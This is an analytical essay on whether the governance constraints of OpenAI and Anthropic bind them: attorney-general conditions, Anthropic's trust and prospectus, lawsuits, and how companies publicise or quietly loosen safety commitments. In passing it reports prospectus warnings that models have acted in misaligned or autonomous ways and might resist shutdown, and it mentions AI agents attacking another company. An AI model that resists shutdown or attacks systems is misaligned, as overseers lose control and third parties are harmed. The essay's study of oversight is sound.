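State officials had more leverage over OpenAI than DeepMind's managers had over Google. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware charity based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest lawyers, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained before agreeing not to object to the 2025 recapitalization.

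The most important concern safety, appointments and supervision:

- On safety and security questions, directors of the public benefit corporation may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model, "up to and including halting the release", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
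- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors.
- OpenAI must give the officials 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights, and must pay for experts to help them assess it.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the officials' staff every quarter.

The nonprofit's power to remove directors is less exclusive. Transformer reported that the Delaware Attorney General described this power as the nonprofit's alone, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to one-third of them in any 12 months. When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. Removing directors by shareholder vote against the nonprofit's wishes would therefore have required the holders of about 90% of the other shares to agree. Microsoft would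 have had to be among them, because the remaining shareholders held only 47%.

Such a coalition would gain little by removing directors, because the nonprofit would choose their replacements. But the threat of removal could still make directors cautious about offending investors, and it will grow if new share sales dilute the nonprofit's stake.

The conditions also leave out some of what OpenAI once promised. The nonprofit no longer has a reserved right to govern AGI. The duty to put the mission first covers safety and security but not subjects such as lobbying. The corporation adopted OpenAI's Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI did not put that promise in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would need to be there to be legally binding.

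The greatest weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the corporation. A director who approves a release at one meeting may therefore have to decide at another whether to stop it. The officials required annual training on these conflicting duties and, within a year, a second nonprofit director who is not on the corporation's board.

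The nonprofit's warrant may also work against the committee's caution. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises sharply, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed.

### Can a condition set by officials be self-binding?

The 2025 conditions were not self-binding on the definition used here, because OpenAI's leaders did not adopt them out of fear of their own future temptations. They had proposed a structure without most of the conditions, and accepted them when officials could otherwise have blocked the recapitalization. A sincere company and an insincere one would both have signed, so signing is almost no evidence of sincerity or insincerity.

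However, the officials had that leverage only because OpenAI's founders had chosen to create a charity in 2015. An ordinary corporation does not need an attorney general's consent to abandon a promise to the public. Someone who gives a friend his car keys has bound himself, even though it is the friend who later refuses to return them. In the same way, the 2025 conditions could be a result of the founders' original constraint, even though they went against the founders' later wishes.

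That argument would be stronger if the founders had chosen a charity because they wanted officials to supervise them. But a charity can also receive tax-deductible gifts, and the founders' emails show they valued its appeal to recruits. The 2025 conditions are therefore good evidence that the 2015 choice was binding, but weak evidence about why the founders made it.

OpenAI's voluntary actions reveal more about its present leaders than its compliance with obligations does. The signatories of the Not For Private Gain statement proposed five indicators for the first year, some of which go beyond what the officials asked for.

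### The first year against five indicators

The table compares the five indicators with what became public after the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025.

| Indicator | Evidence from the first year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who sit on both boards take their separate duties seriously | No public case of the nonprofit's directors overruling the business | Unclear |
| A new independent director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 | Met |
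| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | Apparently no full-time staff before March 2026 | Late at best |
| Full-time staff and experts for the safety committee | Christiano joined the committee; its staffing is unclear | Partly met |
| Greater openness | Terms of the warrant undisclosed at closing; Kolter silent in public on the 2026 security incidents as of September | Mostly not met |

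Christiano's appointment is the clearest success. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and he later founded a centre that studies whether AI models could threaten their makers. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he joined the nonprofit's board because he thought there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon, and he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make that risk acceptable.

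The attorneys general required a second separate director, but not a critic. OpenAI did more than it had to by choosing one, which counts in favour of its present leaders. It appointed him about seven weeks before the deadline and two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when a respected safety researcher would have been especially useful to its reputation. He asked outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which would include his own committee's decisions.

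So far there is little to verify. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. GPT-6 Astra, rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, began reaching customers on 3 September, six days before Christiano announced that he was joining. The committee therefore either approved the release or chose not to stop it. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

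A committee that had examined Astra carefully might have allowed the release because OpenAI was withholding the most dangerous abilities from most customers, but a committee that approves everything would also have allowed it. Published reasons would help distinguish the two. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to insist that the committee record its reasons for important decisions at the time it makes them. It also asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers.

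### Who can take a mission to court

If OpenAI's directors neglected the mission, very few people could sue them. State attorneys general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, but Tallarita notes that they are usually too busy and short-staffed to supervise charities closely. The 2025 agreements partly address this by giving the attorneys general regular meetings, advance notice and specific promises to enforce.

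Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private citizen. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

The jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI stopped at the first question on the verdict form, whether he had sued in time, so they never decided whether his allegations were true, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit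 Restructuring*.

Time limits on lawsuits are a serious obstacle to enforcing a mission that changes slowly. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. He testified that he understood the full change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier.

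A charity might move away from its purpose in ten small steps over ten years. A donor who sues after the second step has little to complain about, but one who trusts the founders until the tenth may be too late to sue.

Musk's ownership of xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, gave him the kind of strong incentive that Tallarita wants outsiders to have, but OpenAI's lawyer used it against him, calling the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Someone with no personal interest would have looked more sincere, but would probably not have paid for years of litigation.

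Musk promised to appeal, though Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described an appeal under way that July, but that appeal was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. The dismissal of Musk's claims shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the founders were sincere.

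Only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission. Delaware law requires those suing to own together at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million when that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $30 billion. Once its shares began trading in November 2026, the $2 million threshold applied, and about 24,000 shares were enough to meet it. The public offering made Anthropic's mission far cheaper to enforce in principle, because a small charity could now buy enough shares to sue.

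Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. A balancing decision is generally lawful if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not act irrationally. The duty is more useful to directors who want to refuse money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly reject Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price.

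### The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but more slowly than its terms allowed. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years, or sooner if the company raised enough money. The company raised the money early, so by AI Lab Watch's reading of the charter, the trust gained that right in November 2024.

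| Date | Event | Directors chosen by the trust | Directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joins | 1 | 4 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains the right to a majority | 1 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 | 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 | 7 |
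| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 | 6 |

Liddell's place in the table is inferred. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it did not say who had chosen him. Two months later, it announced that Narasimhan's arrival had given the trust's appointees a majority, which requires a fourth appointee besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Kingston thought Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei than Liddell. But loops found that common stockholders had chosen both Amodeis, which leaves Liddell as the fourth appointee.

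The trust got its majority more than a year before the four-year deadline Anthropic had publicly promised, but 17 months after it apparently gained the right to one in November 2024. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned. The trust had not replaced him when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, almost two years after the trust apparently gained that right.

The makeup of the board may explain part of the delay. After Hastings joined, the trust's appointees held two of the five seats, and the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen, held the other three. The trust could have taken a third seat immediately only by displacing one of them. Instead, it waited until the board grew to seven. Waiting avoided a fight with the founders, which may have been sensible, since the trustees had seen what happened to OpenAI's board. But the trust has therefore not yet taken a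 seat from anyone who wanted to keep it.

The vacancy left the board evenly divided, with the tie-breaking vote on the founders' side. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", but an empty seat counts as authorized. Filling it now requires the nominating committee's consent, and Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. If so, the trust, having left the seat empty for months, may be unable to recover its majority without their approval.

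The trustees have mostly chosen experienced executives. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Their experience of regulated industries and government is relevant, but neither specializes in controlling AI systems. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that two of the trust's founding trustees had left, including Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

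### Does an unused power tell us anything?

The trust has not publicly removed a director or forced Anthropic to reverse a decision. It may never have needed to, perhaps because its power deters the founders from making proposals that its directors would reject. Or the trustees may be unwilling to use that power.

The trust's silence is weak evidence that it is passive. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a serious dispute, and that a determined trust would intervene publicly in one but a passive trust never would. A determined trust would then have about a 73% chance (0.9³) of staying silent for three years, while a passive one would certainly stay silent. An observer who first thought the two equally likely would now put the probability that the trust is determined at about 42%. The silence is even weaker evidence if serious disputes are rarer or if the trust usually settles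 them privately.

The trust can appoint a director whenever a seat is vacant, but it may wait years for a scandal that justifies dismissing someone. Delays in appointing directors are therefore better evidence that the trust is cautious or slow than the absence of a dismissal is. The trustees may have been looking for a candidate willing to join the board of a company about to go public, and a bad appointment could do more damage than a late one. That excuse is reasonable for a few months but weaker for the longer gap after November 2024.

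The trust's directors faced at least one important decision in February 2026, when the board unanimously approved the rewrite that removed Anthropic's commitment to pause. Kreps and Hastings were directors then, and Liddell had joined 11 days earlier. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics also thought the old commitment unworkable, so directors devoted to the mission could have voted for the change. But if they had doubts, they did not vote against it or delay it for an outside review, and nobody has published their reasons.

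## How the constraints were advertised

The marketing test compares how openly a company discusses a constraint when it adopts it and when it weakens it. Anthropic, for example, promoted its commitment to pause for more than two years, but its directors have not explained their vote to end it.

A company that adopts a constraint only to impress others can be expected to publicise it when it wants money, staff or political goodwill, and to say little about the clauses that would let it escape. Publicity alone is weak evidence of insincerity, though, because a sincere company may publicise its constraints just as much. It may want credit for what it is giving up, or want outsiders to know the rule so that they can complain if the company breaks it. Honest charities also routinely engage in beneficence signaling, which means trying to persuade an audience that their work serves the public.

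Sincere and insincere companies should differ more in how they publicize the weakening of a constraint than in how they announce a new one. Suppose that 90% of sincere companies and 95% of insincere ones announce a new constraint prominently. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so a prominent announcement is barely evidence either way. Suppose also that when companies weaken a constraint, 70% of the sincere ones announce the change just as prominently, but only 25% of the insincere ones do. Consider a company that announced its constraint prominently and later weakened it, and an observer who, after allowing for the weakening itself, thinks the company is 50% likely to be sincere. Once she also accounts for how it publicized both the constraint and the change, her estimate falls to 27% if it made the change quietly and rises to 73% if it announced the change prominently.

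Four measures help an outsider judge a company's candor: when it advertised the constraint, to whom, whether it mentioned how the constraint could end, and how much notice it gave of changes. A gym might hang a "cancel any time" banner every January, when most people join, without mentioning that its contract allows it to add a cancellation fee. If it adds the fee in March, in an email headed "Updates to our terms", it does badly on all four. An AI developer has a similar incentive to advertise its constraints during a funding round or a government hearing.

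### What a badge can hide

The chemical industry is the best-known cautionary example of advertised self-restraint. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body for large American producers, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes on pollution and safety and could tell the public that they had, but the association had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

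King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They measured each factory's emissions against the level expected for its size and industry, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions that federal law requires factories to report. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

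Emissions were falling across American industry in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise a reduction it would have made anyway. Members did not necessarily join in bad faith, since heavy polluters had the most to fear from the public after Bhopal and perhaps also the hardest engineering problems. But someone who used membership to choose a cleaner company would, on average, have chosen a dirtier one.

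King and Lenox could find this out only because the law required every factory, member or not, to report its emissions. AI developers publish nothing comparable about how often they override a safety rule or how well they guard their models, so researchers have mostly had to score what the companies choose to disclose.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

The White House secured a set of eight commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety.

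In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the original text. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into separate indicators for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and scored an indicator 1 if they found documents showing that the company had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

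The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

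These figures measure disclosure, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without reporting it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The low score on model weights is especially hard to interpret, because describing defences in detail may help thieves. Some signatories also mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

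A high score doesn't show that the company made a sacrifice either. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports so that companies would control their own scores. In May 2024, within the study period, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised its safety researchers, but under that rule the report could not count against OpenAI. The study also cannot show whether a company did anything because of its promise, since many developers were already testing their models and publishing the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed after signing.

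The commitments were also narrower than the publicity suggested. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, it did not apply to a company whose models never passed that level. The version that companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than each company's own best, which was harder to avoid.

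### The trust on the website and in the prospectus

A prospectus is a better check on a company's marketing because the company can be sued over it. Under American securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a materially false claim, and the company is generally liable even for an honest mistake. A web page carries much less legal risk. Where the two differ, the prospectus better shows what the company's lawyers were prepared to defend.

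Anthropic published its page on the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and filed its first public prospectus on 26 October 2026. The table compares several public claims with the corresponding terms. Some of the terms come from documents that Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, read alongside the prospectus. The description of the founders' pledges as non-binding comes from Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

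| Subject | What Anthropic or its leaders told the public | Legal terms or prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The trust "is an independent body" | The trust is "intended to operate as an independent body" |
| Board majority | The trust "will elect a majority of the board within 4 years" | The trust's directors make up a majority of authorized seats, and one of them needs a committee's consent |
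| Enforcement | The company and long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust (its lawyers' account) | Outside stockholders need 10% of certain voting shares for a year |
| Founders' wealth | Each founder will give away 80% | The pledges are non-binding |
| Delay | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" | Assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model |

Some of these differences reflect only legal caution. Lawyers write "intended to" because nobody can guarantee how five trustees will behave, and a company with a sincere trust would probably use the same words. The enforcement terms matter more, because the trust's lawyers had given no numbers in 2023. The trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus, lets outsiders sue only if they hold at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the trustees' shares and the founders' Class F share. They must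 hold that stake for a year before suing and keep it throughout the case.

Shareholders need 10% of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares to enforce the trust. There are at most 12 billion of these shares, so that stake could cost about $100 billion at the offering price, which puts enforcement out of reach for almost everyone outside the company. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the trust as well. A shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue over the company's duty to balance profit with public benefit, but not to enforce the trust. Readers of the 2023 page could not have worked out how few people could enforce it, because Anthropic disclosed the 10% threshold only when it was raising money from the public and the law required disclosure.

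Other details count in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its 2021 investment documents, two years before it advertised the idea. Investors knew about it, but a limit on their influence was unlikely to attract them. When the company announced the trust, it called it an experiment and wrote, "We’re not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". It also volunteered that stockholders could override the trustees, which a company interested only in the impression could have left out, though it did not say how large a majority they would need.

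The prospectus is still a sales document, and including a promise in it doesn't make the promise binding. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses in the prospectus of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose", which refers to the benefit of humanity. Google put "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and by 2011 the Federal Trade Commission had charged it with deceiving users about their privacy. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing.

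### What investors heard about danger and lost revenue

Investors sue companies that make their prospects look better than they are, so lawyers cut back promises and add warnings. Exaggerating a danger carries almost no legal risk, so the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weaker evidence of its beliefs than they seem.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, but Anthropic's includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that models might resist being shut down, and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. The first of the 88 risk factors, according to Mint, is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic wrote of its efforts to reduce the risks that "there can be no assurance that our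 efforts will be successful".

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down the danger. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most failures of control as ordinary engineering problems. In his view, the company wanted credit for a grand mission while trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company", and understated its willingness to pay for safety. The position of the first risk factor is only partial evidence against him, because a model that hacks into another company's computers is a much smaller problem than the one Anthropic's founders say they fear most.

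If he is right about the costs, Anthropic may either be willing to pay for safety and have avoided alarming investors, or have exaggerated its willingness to everyone else. Observers who trust the company's leaders will tend to favour the first explanation, and sceptics the second.

The prospectus does contain some costs, however, and investors are the audience least likely to admire them:

- Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals without similar limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.
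- It disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports.
- It wrote that refusing to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). It added that the Pentagon had suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it drop those limits.

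The claim about lost revenue would be weak evidence on its own, since it flatters the company and investors are unlikely to sue over it. It is believable mainly because the government's court filings confirm the dispute. The warning about slower progress is more persuasive, because Anthropic was asking people to buy its shares while telling them that it might progress more slowly than its competitors.

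Anthropic was also fairly open with investors about the scope of its limits. The founders' letter lists "intelligence collection" among the government work the company already does, along with child services and cybersecurity. Critics found this hard to reconcile with the letter's warning about surveillance states, and the founders did not address the apparent conflict. But a company that wanted its limits to look broader than they are would probably have left that work out of a letter that journalists were certain to read.

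Then, on the day the shares began trading, Amodei told the public "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems until it was confident they were safe. This goes further than the safety policy in force, which allows the company to proceed even after concluding that a danger is high. Sharma notes that the final decision generally rests with the chief executive and one other officer. Either Amodei was making a new promise, which Anthropic could confirm by amending the policy, or he was overstating what the existing policy requires.

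The timing of his statement is ambiguous. Investors had agreed the night before to pay $83 a share, and Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A promise meant to raise the offering price should have come earlier. But companies have to be careful about what they say while selling shares, and Anthropic had declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions for that reason. The promise may also have been meant for staff and lawmakers, who had reason to wonder how a stock market listing would affect the company's caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors even cover Amodei's reputation, so the company evidently considers it part of its value.

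### OpenAI's description of its new structure

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so nobody can yet compare its marketing with a prospectus. Readers can instead compare the marketing with OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its agreements with the two attorneys general.

On 28 October 2025, Taylor announced that the recapitalization "maintains the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim is defensible if it refers to the power to appoint directors, because OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, whereas Anthropic's trust freely elects three of seven. It is doubtful if it refers to independence, because nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the corporation's.

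Taylor described the change as "simplifying" the corporate structure and never mentioned the profit cap, although its removal was the largest concession to investors. He told readers that the nonprofit would receive more shares if the company reached a "valuation milestone", but did not mention the tenfold rise in the share price or the 15-year wait. A reader who knew nothing of OpenAI's history would have concluded that the nonprofit had gained $130 billion without giving anything up.

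Taylor also left out the rule that directors must decide safety questions on the mission alone, which would have helped his case. That rule is in the new certificate of incorporation, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, and it is stronger than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors. Perhaps OpenAI preferred not to draw investors' attention to it on the day they received ordinary shares, or perhaps Taylor thought most readers would care more about the $25 billion commitment to health research and AI's risks. Either way, selective marketing can understate how tightly a company has bound itself.

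### Notice of the changes

The table sets the publicity for several constraints beside the notice that companies gave when they weakened them.

| Change | Publicity for the original constraint | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap begins to rise by 20% a year | Public announcement in 2019, with the multiple of 100 | No known announcement; The Economist reported it in November 2023 |
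| OpenAI removes the cap | As above | Announced in May 2025, omitted from Taylor's post in October |
| OpenAI fails to deliver 20% of its computing power | Public pledge, July 2023 | None |
| OpenAI drops its ban on military uses | Published usage policy | Explained after The Intercept reported it |
| Anthropic makes its safeguards depend on competitors | Published policy and a statement for the British government | In the new text, but missing from the list of notable changes |
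| Anthropic ends its commitment to pause | As above | Announcement and an interview with TIME |

xAI made no known announcement when it reportedly gave up its benefit-corporation status. If the company had seldom mentioned the status before, its silence reveals less than OpenAI's silence about the rising cap.

OpenAI shows the widest gap between how it publicized a constraint and how it publicized loosening it. It published the 100-fold limit when it was recruiting staff and explaining itself to a suspicious public, but only a journalist's reporting revealed the limit's yearly increase. Anthropic was similarly quiet about its exception for competitors, but it published the exception in a document that anyone could compare with the old version. It gave much fuller notice of the repeal in 2026, when it explained its reasons and accepted the bad press.

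Even that openness may deserve less credit, because reporters and critics were certain to notice the end of Anthropic's best-known safety promise, just as two attorneys general were certain to notice the end of OpenAI's cap. The earlier example assumed that 25% of insincere companies would announce a loosening. If concealment were hopeless, perhaps 65% would, and the likelihood ratio for an open announcement would fall from 2.8 to about 1.1. The quiet changes are more revealing, because the company had a real choice about whether to mention them.

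Some unannounced changes are also innocent. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter and found that the earliest, from 2021, committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to the "long term benefit of humanity", which is vaguer in one respect but more demanding in another, since it asks directors to think about the distant future. A company that made a harmless edit without announcing it would leave the same record as one hiding something, so an observer has to decide whether the change loosened the commitment before counting the silence against the company.

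Anthropic will find it harder to make quiet changes now that its shares trade publicly. A listed company must file charter amendments, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. Public benefit corporations must also report on their mission at least every two years, though the law requires no independent audit. More disclosure will help outsiders monitor Anthropic, but it will make the company's candor weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would have to file the same documents. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak. Until then, outsiders will depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish, what the attorneys general disclose, and any private correspondence that another lawsuit reveals.
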